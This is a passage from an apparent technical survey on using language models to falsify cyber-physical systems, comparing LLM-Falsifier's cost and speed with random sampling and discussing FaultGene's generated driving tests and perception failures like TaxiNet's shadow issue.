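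### When a model call is worth the wait

The experiments with LLM-Falsifier cost about $100 in fees. On the transmission, each round with gpt-5-mini took 82 seconds, while a simulation took 0.36 seconds. For the if-then requirement with a limit of 50, LLM-Falsifier needed 4.7 rounds on average, or more than six minutes. Random sampling needed 251 simulations, which would take about a minute and a half.

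LLM-Falsifier is faster than random sampling when each simulation takes longer than about 1.6 seconds. At a minute per simulation, LLM-Falsifier would need 11 minutes and random sampling more than four hours. These times are approximate because the measurements come from different computers, but a language model could clearly save time when the simulator is slow.

### Driving and camera-based systems

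Driving simulators are often that slow, but the LLM-Falsifier and GLLMPro papers report no tests on one, or on any system with a camera. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, trained a language model to write driving tests. It takes a Scenic program and a description of a fault, such as dropped camera frames, and writes a new program that reproduces the fault's effects. On new combinations of scene and fault, 89% of its programs for one driving system compiled and ran, compared with 55% for a language model without this training. The model writes each test in one pass, without using scores from earlier runs, so these results don't show whether it would find a failure in fewer simulations than a sampler.

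Common sense might help find some perception failures. A tester who knows that traffic cones are orange could try an orange car early, and dim morning light is an obvious condition to test for a taxiing aircraft. But it took random runs to reveal TaxiNet's trouble with the aircraft's own shadow on bright afternoons. A search guided by common sense would probably test such scenes late, even though they are the ones engineers are most likely to have overlooked.
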